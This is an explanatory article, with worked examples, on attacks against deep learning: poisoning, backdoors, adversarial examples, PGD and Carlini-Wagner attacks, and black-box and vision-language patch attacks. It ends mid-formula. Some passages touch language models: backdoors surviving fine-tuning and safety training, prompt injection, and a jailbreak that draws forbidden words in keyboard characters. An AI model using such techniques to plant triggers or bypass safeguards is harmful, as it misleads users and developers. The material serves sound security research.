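# Adversarial examples, universal adversarial patches, data poisoning and backdoors: attacks on each stage of the deep learning pipeline

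## What can an attacker change at each stage of a deep learning pipeline?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data, and of ways to resist them. Deep learning, the branch of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, offers an attacker several points of entry. The behaviour of a finished model depends on the examples it learned from, the code that trained it, the file that stores it and the input that reaches it. Engineers call the whole sequence, from collecting data to running the model for its users, a pipeline. The best-known attacks on it are these:

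- An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a trained model gives a wrong answer.
- A universal perturbation is one fixed, faint change that causes errors when added to many different inputs; an adversarial patch does the same with a visible pattern placed in the scene.
- Data poisoning is the addition or alteration of training data so that the resulting model misbehaves.
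- A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, such as a particular sticker or phrase.

The earliest attacks, in 2004 and 2006, targeted spam filters and software that detected computer worms. Efficient methods for finding adversarial examples against neural networks followed in 2013, and the first backdoor attack through poisoned images in 2017. These lines of research developed almost independently (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, *Attacks in Adversarial Machine Learning*, 2023), and their vocabularies differ. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) numbered NIST AI 100-2 E2025, provides a common vocabulary. It classifies an attack by the type of AI system, the stage at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

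### A classifier, its loss and its gradient

Our example is a program that names traffic signs. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) published data for such a program in *Man vs. Computer*. The data consist of 51,840 photographs of German road signs, each labeled with one of 43 classes. A classifier for these photographs is a function that takes a photograph's pixel values and returns a score for each class. Its answer is the class with the highest score. The adjustable numbers inside the function are its parameters, most of which are called weights.

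Kira, in *Machine Learning Applications*, works through a case small enough to do by hand. The image has four pixels, with values 56, 231, 24 and 2, and the possible classes are cat, dog and ship. Each class has one weight per pixel plus a constant, which makes fifteen parameters. For "dog" the weights are 1.5, 1.3, 2.1 and 0 and the constant is 3.2, so the score is

1.5 × 56 + 1.3 × 231 + 2.1 × 24 + 0 × 2 + 3.2 = 437.9.

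The scores for "cat" (−96.8) and "ship" are both well below the score for "dog", so the classifier outputs "dog". A deep network stacks many such layers with a simple non-linear function between them, and may have millions or billions of parameters.

Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answers are. A common way to compute the loss is to turn the scores into probabilities, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total, and then take minus the logarithm of the correct class's probability. In another of Kira's examples, scores of 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog become probabilities of 0.13, 0.87 and 0.00. If the picture shows a cat, the loss is −log 0.13, or about 2.04. If cat had received the 0.87, the loss would have been only 0.14.

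The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each of which measures how fast the loss changes as that parameter increases. If raising one weight from 0.34 to 0.3401 lowers the loss from 1.25347 to 1.25322, the slope is −2.5, so that weight should go up. If the slope for the next weight is 0.6, that one should go down. To reduce the loss, gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, computes the slopes again, and repeats this many times, usually on a small batch of examples at each step. In practice, software uses calculus to compute all the slopes at once instead of testing weights one by one.

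The attacks use the same machinery. Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, write training as a search over the parameters θ for the lowest loss on inputs x with correct labels y:

min over θ of loss(θ, x, y).

An attacker who faces a finished model holds θ fixed and searches over the input for the highest loss:

max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y).

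Here δ is the change to the input and Δ is the set of changes the attacker may make. The software that computes gradients for the weights can compute them for the pixels just as easily. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters some of the training pairs (x, y), and ordinary training then arrives at a different θ.

### How large a change may be

Without a limit on Δ, the second search would be trivial, because an attacker could replace the stop sign with a picture of a different sign. Researchers therefore limit the size of the change to a perturbation budget, ε. They measure that size with a norm, a rule that combines many small changes into a single number.

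Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the attacker raises one by 3 and lowers the other by 4. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel, here 4. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, √(3² + 4²) = 5. With a budget of ε = 4, the attack is allowed under L-infinity but not under L2. On a graph with one pixel on each axis, the L-infinity budget is a square around the original image, and the L2 budget is a circle that fits inside the square.

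The gap between the L-infinity and L2 norms grows with the number of pixels. A colour picture of 40 by 40 pixels consists of 4,800 numbers, each usually between 0 and 255. If the attacker shifts every number by 2, the L-infinity norm is still 2, but the L2 norm is about 139. An L2 limit of that size would also let the attacker change a single number by 139. A value of ε can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is known. *Holistic Adversarial Robustness of Deep Learning Models* (Chen and Liu, 2022) also lists L1, the sum of all the changes (7 in the two-pixel case), and L0, the number of values changed (2), which suits attacks that alter a few pixels heavily.

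All of these approximate what a person would notice, sometimes poorly. A slight rotation of a sign changes many pixel values by a lot, but a driver would hardly see it. Mądry and colleagues mention small rotations and shifts among the changes that norms fail to capture. Text has no pixels to adjust by small amounts, so an attacker has to swap characters or words while keeping the meaning. Someone who disguises malware has to make sure the altered program still runs.

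### From data collection to deployment

Vassilev and colleagues divide the life of a predictive model into training and deployment stages, and list six capabilities an attacker may have. A finer division shows more clearly where each capability comes from.

The pipeline begins with collecting and labelling data. For the traffic signs, Stallkamp and colleagues filmed about ten hours of daytime driving and labelled the signs by hand, producing 144,769 images of 2,416 physical signs. They then removed short sequences, rare classes and surplus frames. An outsider had little chance to interfere because one team did both the filming and the labelling. Larger datasets are more exposed because their builders often take material from web pages, volunteers or outside suppliers, and thorough checks are difficult at that scale.

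An attacker who contributes to such a dataset can add pictures, alter them or give them false labels. NIST calls this capability training data control, and it makes data poisoning possible. It also lets the attacker plant a backdoor, for example by submitting pictures of stop signs that all carry a yellow sticker and the label "speed limit 80". Sometimes the attacker supplies the examples but somebody else labels them. Malware detection often works this way, because anyone can submit a file to a threat-intelligence platform, where antivirus signatures or other outside methods determine the label. Vassilev and colleagues call this restriction "label limit" and list it among the attacker's capabilities. Poisoning without control over the labels is called clean-label poisoning.

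During training, an attacker may control the code or the computation without touching the data. Customers who lack hardware or expertise send their data to a company that trains the model for them, and a dishonest company can plant a backdoor. Training code also relies on open-source libraries that few users audit. One attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe tampers only with the random numbers used in dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, and lowers the model's performance on classes the attacker chooses. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, identify six ways to insert a backdoor. They think poisoned code requires the least from the attacker, who needs no access to the victim's data or architecture, and could affect the most victims. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model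 and send their updates to a central server, and any of them can send a malicious update. Attacks that act directly on the parameters, as this one does, are called model poisoning.

Many developers skip most of the training by starting from a model that someone else has published. An attacker can download a popular model, retrain it on crafted examples and upload the result for others to use. An attacker can also tamper with an honestly trained model. Wu and colleagues describe attacks that edit the stored weights or flip individual bits in the memory of the device running the model.

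Language models add steps to this part of the pipeline. A developer first pretrains a network to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, better dataset, such as ideal answers written by people. In a common last step, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is trained to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Each step uses new data, which an attacker could poison. Different organisations often carry out different steps, so a flaw in one pretrained model can spread to many products. Later training does not reliably remove such a flaw. Vassilev and colleagues cite experiments in which backdoors survived a downstream user's fine-tuning, and others in which they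 survived additional safety training.

Before release, the developer tests the model on examples held back from training. Stallkamp and colleagues held back 12,630 images. They kept all photographs of the same physical sign in one subset, so that a network could not score well by recognising a sign it had already seen. The best convolutional networks, a type of neural network suited to images, outperformed the human participants on this test. Such a test measures clean accuracy, the accuracy on ordinary inputs. Poisoning that damages the model in general lowers clean accuracy, so the developer may notice it. A backdoor barely changes clean accuracy, because the test images do not contain the trigger. Testing is therefore the only stage at which a backdoor attacker does nothing, according to Gao and colleagues.

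After deployment, the weights normally stay fixed and the attacker changes the input, by altering either the image file or the physical sign in front of the camera. NIST calls this capability "testing data control", a misleading name because it refers to the inputs of a deployed model, not the developer's test set. Attacks that change only the model's input are called evasion attacks, and they include adversarial examples, universal perturbations and adversarial patches. A backdoor attack also requires control of the input after deployment, because someone has to present the trigger. Vassilev and colleagues describe backdoor attacks as the only ones in the literature that require control of both training data and deployed inputs, although they add that control of the source code can also be used to plant a backdoor.

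An attacker may also have query access, which means they can submit inputs and read the model's outputs, as any customer of an online service can. Other attacks at deployment include privacy attacks, which extract information about the training data; model theft, which reconstructs a model from its outputs; and prompt injection, which inserts an attacker's instructions into the text that a language model reads.

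Some developers keep updating a model after deployment with data gathered in use, so the inputs it receives become later training examples.

### What the attacker wants and knows

Attackers with the same access may have different goals. An attack on availability makes a system unreliable for everyone, as when poisoned data causes the sign reader to misread signs of every kind. An attack on integrity makes the system produce an output that suits the attacker, such as "speed limit 80" for a certain stop sign, while its other outputs may stay correct. Evasion attacks and backdoors usually target integrity, while poisoning can target either. NIST's taxonomy also includes compromising privacy and, for generative systems only, enabling misuse, which means getting around the owner's restrictions on outputs.

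The word "targeted" means different things in evasion and poisoning. In evasion, the target is a specific wrong class. The attacker wants the model to classify a stop sign as "speed limit 80", for example, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class. Every targeted success would also count as an untargeted one, so the two success rates are not directly comparable. In poisoning, the target is one or a few particular images, which the attacker leaves unaltered while corrupting the training data so that the model gets those images wrong.

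The last of NIST's dimensions is the attacker's knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including its architecture, training data and any defences. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers study the white-box case because a defence that holds against such an attacker should hold against weaker ones. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. Some services answer queries with a confidence score for each class, while others return only the most likely label, which gives the attacker less information. Grey-box attackers fall in between and may, for example, know the architecture but not the weights.

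Knowing a model is separate from being able to change it. A white-box evasion attacker may know every weight but be unable to alter any of them. Someone with access to part of the training data can plant a backdoor, typically without knowing the model or how its developer will train it, as Chen and Liu point out.

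## How does an adversarial example change a trained model's answer?

An adversarial example shifts the input far enough to move the model's scores from one class to another. To find such a shift, the attacker solves the second search problem of the previous section, now with the budget written out:

max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here ‖δ‖ is the size of the change under the chosen norm. Every pixel must also stay within its normal range, or the result is no longer an image. This is the untargeted attack. A targeted attack pulls the model towards a chosen wrong class t instead:

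min over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, t), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Some researchers turn the problem round. They fix the outcome and look for the smallest change that produces it:

min over δ of ‖δ‖, such that the model assigns x + δ to class t.

This last version measures how close the nearest mistake is, which helps in studying a model's sensitivity. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, consider it a poor test of security, because a real attacker would use the largest change allowed to make the wrong answer as confident as possible. An input that barely crosses the boundary between two classes stops working if the defender shifts the decision threshold slightly. They recommend raising ε step by step and plotting the model's accuracy at each value. Two models with equal accuracy on clean inputs can have very different curves.

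### From spam filters to neural networks

The first targets were linear models, such as spam filters that give each word a weight and add up the weights of the words in an email. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen edits could get spam past such a filter and leave the message readable. The spammer misspells words that count heavily towards spam and adds words common in legitimate mail, starting with the largest weights so that few edits are needed. Before 2010 researchers had proposed training filters with more even weights so that spammers would have to edit more words.

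Many people then expected non-linear classifiers to be harder to fool. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files and attacked it. Their most aggressive strategy succeeded on only 0.025% of the malicious files against a non-linear classifier. Biggio and Roli point out that this strategy suited linear classifiers, so its failure was weak evidence that non-linear classifiers would resist a better attack.

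*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, first presented in 2013) describes a gradient-based attack on a detector whose score g(x) is positive for malicious files and negative for legitimate ones. The attack moves the file's features a small step against the gradient of g, recomputes the gradient and repeats. If a step exceeds the permitted distance from the original file, the algorithm moves the features back to the edge of the permitted region.

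Biggio and colleagues tried this on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files. The detectors counted how often certain keywords occurred in a file and were set to raise a false alarm on 0.5% of harmless files. Against a linear support vector machine (a classifier that places its boundary as far as possible from the training examples on either side), adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough. Neural networks looked much more robust at first, but only because their score was nearly flat far from the boundary, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stopped after a few steps. When the researchers added a term that drew the features towards those of legitimate files, the search could continue and many more files evaded the networks.

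Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) arrived at gradient-based attacks independently in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it to a different class. They expected the object or its background to change visibly, but the changes were almost invisible.

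Their method minimises the size of the change, multiplied by a constant c, plus the loss for the target class. It uses a general-purpose optimiser called L-BFGS to solve this for a series of values of c, searching for the smallest change that fools the network. The method found an adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network. In one demonstration, AlexNet, an image classifier of the time, labelled every altered photograph in a set "ostrich". The average change was about 0.0065 on a scale where pixel values run from 0 to 1.

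Random noise does far less harm than computed changes. When Szegedy and colleagues tested a classifier on handwritten digits, computed changes with a typical size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced its accuracy to zero. Random noise about sixteen times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but the classifier still got 51% of them right.

### An example with 10,000 inputs

A linear score shows how computed changes can change the answer much more easily than random ones of the same size. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01 and adds up the results. A positive total means "stop sign" and a negative total means "speed limit 80". The clean image scores 0.6, and the attacker may change each input by at most 0.01.

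The attacker lowers every input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and raises every input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change reduces the score by only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, but all 10,000 changes together reduce it by 1.0, from 0.6 to −0.4, which flips the model's answer. Any change above 0.006 per input would have been enough.

Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each input to decide whether to raise or lower it by 0.01. Each change still moves the score by 0.0001, but about half raise it and half lower it, so they largely cancel. The typical size of the net change grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is √10,000 × 0.0001 = 0.01, and the score stays very close to 0.6. To move the score by 0.6 with random signs, the attacker would need to change each input by about 0.6, which is 100 times the 0.006 needed with the right signs.

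Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) show in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that an attacker can move a linear model's score by ε × m × n, where n is the number of inputs, m is the average magnitude of the weights and ε is the most that each input may change. A larger image has more inputs, so the score can move further even though the largest change to any one input (the L-infinity norm) stays the same. They confirmed this on a linear classifier that separates handwritten 3s from 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε set to 0.25, it misclassified 99% of the altered digits, compared with 1.6% of the clean ones. Deep networks are not linear, and the next section covers how far this formula explains their errors.

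### One step: the fast gradient sign method

In a deep network no pixel has a fixed weight, because its effect on the output depends on all the others. The gradient of the loss does, however, give a slope for each pixel at the current image. Goodfellow and colleagues treat these slopes as if they were the weights of a linear model and apply the same recipe:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, x, y)).

The symbol ∇ₓ stands for the list of slopes of the loss, one per pixel. The attacker runs the image through the network, computes the loss for the correct label and works backwards through the layers to get the slopes. The attacker then raises each pixel by ε if its slope is positive and lowers it by ε if its slope is negative, regardless of how steep the slope is. An L-infinity budget allows a change of ε at every pixel, so there is no reason to use less. Under an L2 budget, the best step would follow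 the gradient itself, with larger changes where the slopes are steeper. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the slopes of the loss for the target class t and reverses the direction of each change.

The fast gradient sign method is faster than L-BFGS because it needs only a single gradient for each image, whereas L-BFGS solves a long optimisation problem. This speed made it practical to generate adversarial examples by the thousand, and even to produce them during training as a defence.

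The best-known demonstration uses a photograph of a panda and GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet's large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The budget was 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence. It labelled the altered picture, which looks identical, "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018).

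Goodfellow and colleagues also measured how often the method works across whole test sets. With a budget of 0.25 on handwritten digits, a shallow classifier misread 99.9% of the altered images. A deeper network misread 89.4% of them, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read the digits easily at this budget because the images are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, a budget of 0.1 caused errors on 87.15% of the altered images.

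The method's weakness is that it takes one long, straight step. The slopes are accurate only close to the original image and may have changed by the end of the step. In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) tested the method on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images with the Inception v3 network. Even the smallest budget they tried, 2 on the scale from 0 to 255, halved accuracy. Larger budgets hardly lowered it further until about 32. Accuracy came close to zero only at 128, where the noise is so strong that people cannot recognise the picture either.

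### Many steps: projected gradient descent

The obvious remedy is to take shorter steps and compute new slopes after each one. Kurakin and colleagues call their version the basic iterative method:

x₀ = x, and xₖ₊₁ = Clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ loss(θ, xₖ, y))).

They set the step size α to 1, so each step changes a pixel by one unit. Clipping keeps every pixel within ε of its original value and between 0 and 255. With ε = 8, a pixel that started at 100 stays between 92 and 108. For this ε they took ten steps, two more than a pixel needs to reach either end of that range.

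ImageNet contains many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the network's answer from one breed of sled dog to another. A targeted version of the attack aims for the class the network rated least likely for the image, which might change the answer from a dog to an aeroplane. Even with fairly small limits on the perturbation, this attack made the network misclassify most images.

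Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the iterative attack the standard test under the name projected gradient descent, or PGD. PGD adds a random starting point within the budget, and the attacker can repeat the search from other points and keep the best result. "Projected" refers to the step that moves the image back to the nearest permitted point whenever it leaves the budget. For an L-infinity budget, this is the same clipping as before. Biggio and colleagues had already used such a step in 2013, and Biggio and Roli list it among several ideas that deep learning researchers rediscovered.

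The more original contribution was evidence that the search is reliable. The loss of a deep network has many peaks, and a method that only climbs could easily get stuck on a low one. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The runs ended at many peaks that were far apart but almost equally high. They therefore conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. They acknowledged that there might be a few isolated, much higher peaks that such attacks rarely find.

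The number of steps in an attack matters most against a defended network. One network trained on adversarial examples classified 87.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. With a perturbation budget of 8 out of 255, its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under PGD with seven steps and 45.8% under PGD with twenty. A developer who tested it only with the one-step attack would have overestimated its accuracy under the twenty-step attack by about ten percentage points.

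### The smallest change: the Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, went back to the problem that Szegedy and colleagues had posed, the smallest change that produces a chosen class. For the L2 norm, their attack minimises

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ), where f(x′) = max(highest other score − score of t, −κ).

The scores here are the network's raw outputs, or logits, before the conversion to probabilities. In the earlier example, the scores were 3.2 for cat, 5.1 for car and −1.7 for frog. If the attacker wants "cat", the highest other score is 5.1, so f = 5.1 − 3.2 = 1.9. The value of f falls to zero when the "cat" and "car" scores are equal. If κ is 0, raising the "cat" score further doesn't lower f, so from then on the attack only minimizes the change. If κ is 2, f keeps falling until "cat" leads by 2, which gives a more confident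 wrong answer.

The constant c balances the two terms. When it is too small, the search stays at the original image, and when it is too large, the size of the change has little effect on the search. Carlini and Wagner use binary search to find the smallest c that works, with up to 10,000 optimisation steps for each value. To keep pixels between 0 and 1, they write each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and search over w. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, every value of w gives a valid pixel without clipping.

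Their choice of logits over the usual loss mattered. They compared seven versions of f, and the worst, the ordinary training loss, needed changes up to about three times as large as the best. Near a clean image, the probability of the target class is almost zero and hardly responds to small changes, so the gradient is tiny. They measured a gradient of about 2⁻²⁰ at the clean image and 2⁻¹ at the nearest adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore about a million times too large by the end. Logits change much more evenly between the two images.

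Carlini and Wagner also built L0 and L-infinity versions of their attack and compared them with earlier attacks. The table shows their L-infinity results for randomly chosen target classes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The size of the change is an average over successful attempts only.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: change | CIFAR-10: success | ImageNet: change | ImageNet: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
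| Fast gradient sign | 0.029 | 51% | 0.064 | 2% |
| Iterative gradient sign | 0.014 | 100% | 0.010 | 99% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.013 | 100% | 0.006 | 100% |

Most of the improvement over the fast method comes from taking several steps, and on CIFAR-10 the Carlini-Wagner attack barely beats the iterative one. The choice of target also makes a large difference. When any wrong class counted as success, all three attacks succeeded on every ImageNet picture with a change of 0.004, about one unit out of 255. The Carlini-Wagner attack had a larger advantage under L2, needing an average change of 0.32 on ImageNet, compared with 0.91 for DeepFool, the best earlier untargeted method. The Carlini-Wagner attack is typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier attacks, but still takes no more than a few minutes per image.

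Its main success was against a defence called defensive distillation, which had reduced the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains one network, uses its probabilities as labels for a second, and divides the logits of both by a constant, typically 100, during training. After training, the second network runs without the division. Carlini and Wagner found that its logits were then about 100 times as large as normal, which pushed the probabilities so close to 0 and 1 that the computer rounded the gradient of the loss to exactly zero. The earlier attacks had failed because they had no gradient to follow, much as the first PDF attack had stalled on neural networks, but the adversarial examples still existed. An attack on the logits found one for every image, though it needed somewhat larger changes than on an undefended network. The average L2 size of the change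 rose from 1.76 to 2.2 on digits and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10.

### Attacks without access to the gradient

So far the attacker has known the weights. A black-box attacker has to do without them.

If an online service returns confidence scores, the attacker can estimate the gradient. They slightly raise one colour value of one pixel, submit the image, lower the value, submit the image again and compare the scores. A colour picture of 40 by 40 pixels has 4,800 such values, so a single gradient takes 9,600 queries, and an iterative attack needs many gradients. Methods that need fewer queries change many pixels at once in random directions and combine the results. *Query-Efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples (superceded)* (2017) describes a score-based attack that fooled Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, even though its scores were neither probabilities nor logits.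 The researchers did not count near-synonyms, such as "Persian cat" for a tabby, as successes. In a harder experiment on Inception v3, they required ten adversarial images to keep working when rotated by up to 30 degrees, which took an average of 3.78 million queries per image.

If the service returns only labels, this does not work, because a small change to a pixel usually leaves the label unchanged. The Boundary Attack, the first label-only attack that Vassilev and colleagues describe, instead starts with an image that the model already gets wrong. It moves this image towards the original in small random steps, rejecting any step that restores the correct label, so the image comes to resemble the original but keeps its wrong label. A later version, HopSkipJump, needs fewer queries because it estimates the gradient at the boundary, where small changes do flip the label.

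Recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, according to Vassilev and colleagues, which is few enough to send from an ordinary customer account. The 3.78 million queries above are not a fair comparison, because surviving rotation is a much stricter requirement.

A third method needs few or no queries to the target. The attacker trains their own model, called a surrogate, computes adversarial examples on it with any white-box attack, and submits them to the target. This works because adversarial examples computed on one model tend to fool others, a property called transfer. Biggio and colleagues trained their surrogates on just 100 PDF files, a fifth of the number used to train the target, and got the labels by querying the target once per file. Their attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with full knowledge of the target. Other attackers train several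 surrogates and look for an example that fools all of them, without querying the target.

However, adversarial examples often fail to transfer from one network to another. Szegedy and colleagues computed examples on a digit classifier with two layers of 200 units, and a similar network with two layers of 100 misread 20.3% of them. In the opposite direction, the rate was only 6.6%. Stronger random noise caused no errors in either network, so the size of the changes does not explain the errors. Each example used the smallest change that would fool the first network, so it could easily fail on a second network with a different decision boundary. Carlini and Wagner therefore raised κ to produce high-confidence examples, and those computed on an ordinary network also fooled a distilled one.

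The surrogate's training also affects how well its adversarial examples transfer. The protected CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues had an accuracy of 87.3% on clean images. PGD examples computed on the network itself reduced this to 50.0%. Examples from an independently trained copy with the same protection reduced it to 64.2%, and examples from a copy with ordinary training reduced it only to 86.0%.

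Even a black-box attacker knows something about the target. Biggio and Roli observe that anyone attacking an animal classifier knows that it was trained on pictures of animals and that its inputs are pixels. Someone attacking a malware detector has to find out more, such as whether the detector runs programs and monitors their behavior, because inserting code that never executes is pointless against a detector that does.

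### When not every change is valid

Images are convenient for the attacker because almost any small change to the pixels gives another valid image. Sound is similar. Vassilev and colleagues describe an attack on speech recognition that produces a recording almost indistinguishable from the original, but the system transcribes the new recording as any sentence the attacker chooses.

In text, the gradient may indicate a direction in which to change a word, but there may be no word in that direction. A norm also doesn't show whether a sentence has kept its meaning, since adding one "not" can reverse it. A large change in form can also leave the meaning intact. In one attack on chatbots that Vassilev and colleagues cite, the attacker draws a forbidden word with keyboard characters, and the chatbot gives harmful information even though it blocks the same request in plain English.

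It is hard to remove an object from a malicious PDF without corrupting the file but easy to append new ones, so Biggio and colleagues required that no keyword count decrease. Most later attacks on PDF detectors also only insert content, according to the survey *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018). Keyword counts are whole numbers, so the attack cannot follow the gradient exactly. At each step, it makes the single addition that best matches the gradient's direction. Against a linear detector, it keeps adding the same keyword, usually /Linearized, until that keyword's count reaches the maximum, then moves on to the next.

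The attacker still has to build a file that produces those counts. That was easy here because a comment or an extra page adds the required keyword. In other systems, the features depend on each other, or the software computes them in a way that the attacker cannot reverse. Vassilev and colleagues cite two studies of network security in which methods designed for images produced traffic that could not exist. Newer methods build the dependencies into the search, or change the real program directly and check that it still runs.

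### Vision-language models

Current models that take an image and a question and reply in text are also vulnerable to adversarial examples. Many attacks on them are white-box and use the same gradients as before. Others need access only to the part of the model that processes the image, or rely on transfer from a surrogate. *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (Ai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents HardPatch, an attack for someone who can only submit images and read the replies. Earlier label-only attacks rely on whether a class label changes, whereas HardPatch uses a second program to measure how much the meaning of the reply changes.

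HardPatch first divides the image into equal squares. It blacks out one square at a time, submits the result and compares the model's reply with the original. It then ranks the squares by how much blacking them out changed the reply. Starting with the top-ranked square, it replaces the square with random noise and tries small random variations of that noise. It averages the variations that moved the reply in the desired direction, adds the average to the noise and repeats. If the attack has not succeeded after a fixed number of rounds, it moves to the next square. With M squares in the image, K variations per round and T rounds per square, altering m squares takes at least M + m × T × K queries.

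Ai and colleagues found the attack effective on several models and datasets. Unlike the changes in the panda experiment, the altered squares can be visible, because the attack limits how much of the image it changes but not how strongly. The standard for success is also looser than in that experiment. An untargeted attack counts as successful when the reply differs enough in meaning from the original, even if the new reply still describes the picture accurately. The targeted version is stricter, because the reply has to match a text that the attacker chose in advance.

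## Why do trained models have adversarial examples?

An explanation of adversarial examples has to account for how a network can classify almost every ordinary image correctly and still get nearly all of them wrong after a change too small to see. Szegedy and colleagues suggested in 2013 that the errors lie in tiny pockets of the input space, so small that test images almost never fall in one but so numerous that every image has one nearby. They thought the non-linearity of deep networks made such pockets possible, but did not explain how training would create them. Researchers have since proposed several other explanations and still do not agree, according to *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026).

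### Networks that are too linear

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks have adversarial examples because they are too linear, rather than too non-linear. In the earlier example with 10,000 inputs, tiny changes with the right signs added up to a large change in a linear score. A deep network is not linear overall, but engineers build it from parts that behave linearly over wide ranges, because such networks are easier to train. If the network is nearly linear around an image, tiny changes to the pixels should add up in the same way. Their main evidence was that the fast gradient sign method, which treats the network as linear, usually fools it.

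Later results fit this explanation less well. Attacks that recompute the gradient at every step outperform the one-step method, so the gradient must change even within a small perturbation budget. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) points out that less linear classifiers have not turned out to be more robust.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, also questioned whether a large number of inputs explains adversarial examples. The attacker's total effect grows with the number of pixels, but so does the clean score if the new pixels resemble the old ones. With ten times as many inputs, the clean score in the earlier example would be 6 instead of 0.6, and the attacker would still need to change each input by 0.006. To test this, they enlarged handwritten 3s and 7s from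 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and trained a linear classifier on each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of the test digits took a typical change of roughly 0.16 per pixel at both sizes.

They also showed that linear behaviour alone is not enough to produce adversarial examples, by constructing a linear problem that has none. The left half of every image is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear classifier learns to ignore the left half, so an attacker has to turn the right half grey to reach the boundary, which anyone would notice.

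### A boundary tilted towards the data

Tanay and Griffin base their own explanation on the fact that photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible images. Training determines where the boundary between two classes crosses that part, but hardly constrains the boundary elsewhere.

Suppose an image consists of two numbers. The first is −1 for cats and +1 for dogs, and the second is 0 in every training image. The rule "dog if the first number is positive" is always right, and an attacker has to move an image by 1 to reach the boundary. The rule "dog if the first number plus ten times the second is positive" gives the same answers on all these images. But its boundary passes within 0.1 of each image, so lowering the second number of a dog image by about 0.1 changes the model's answer to cat.

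Real data vary at least slightly in most directions, but a boundary can still tilt a long way without changing many of the classifier's answers. Tanay and Griffin consider normally distributed data whose variance is a million times smaller in one direction than in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees along the low-variance direction changes only 0.2% of the answers.

Tanay and Griffin attributed strong tilting to overfitting, which means fitting accidental details of the training set. In the black-and-white problem, they replaced 5% of the images with pure noise. With regularisation, which limits how closely a classifier can fit individual examples, the classifier's weights stayed within 3 degrees of the line between the two class averages. Without it, the classifier fitted every noise image, its weights tilted 87 degrees away from that line, and barely visible changes could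 fool it. They suspected that deep networks overfit in a similar way, but all their experiments used linear classifiers.

### A few errors in many dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, asked whether a small error rate might be enough by itself to cause adversarial examples. Their two classes are spheres in 500 dimensions with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3. They trained a network on 50 million points, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. But a gradient search along the inner sphere found misclassified points an average of 0.18 away from random starting points. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

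The reason is that almost the whole surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, whichever direction one calls north. In 500 dimensions, a random point's height above or below the equator is typically about 1/√500, or 0.045. Suppose a model misclassifies 1% of the sphere. The errors are furthest from the other points, on average, if they form a single cap around a pole. To cover 1% of the surface, this cap has to extend down to a height of about 0.10, so a typical point is only about 0.10 away from an error. In general, the average distance is at most about

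Φ⁻¹(p) / √n,

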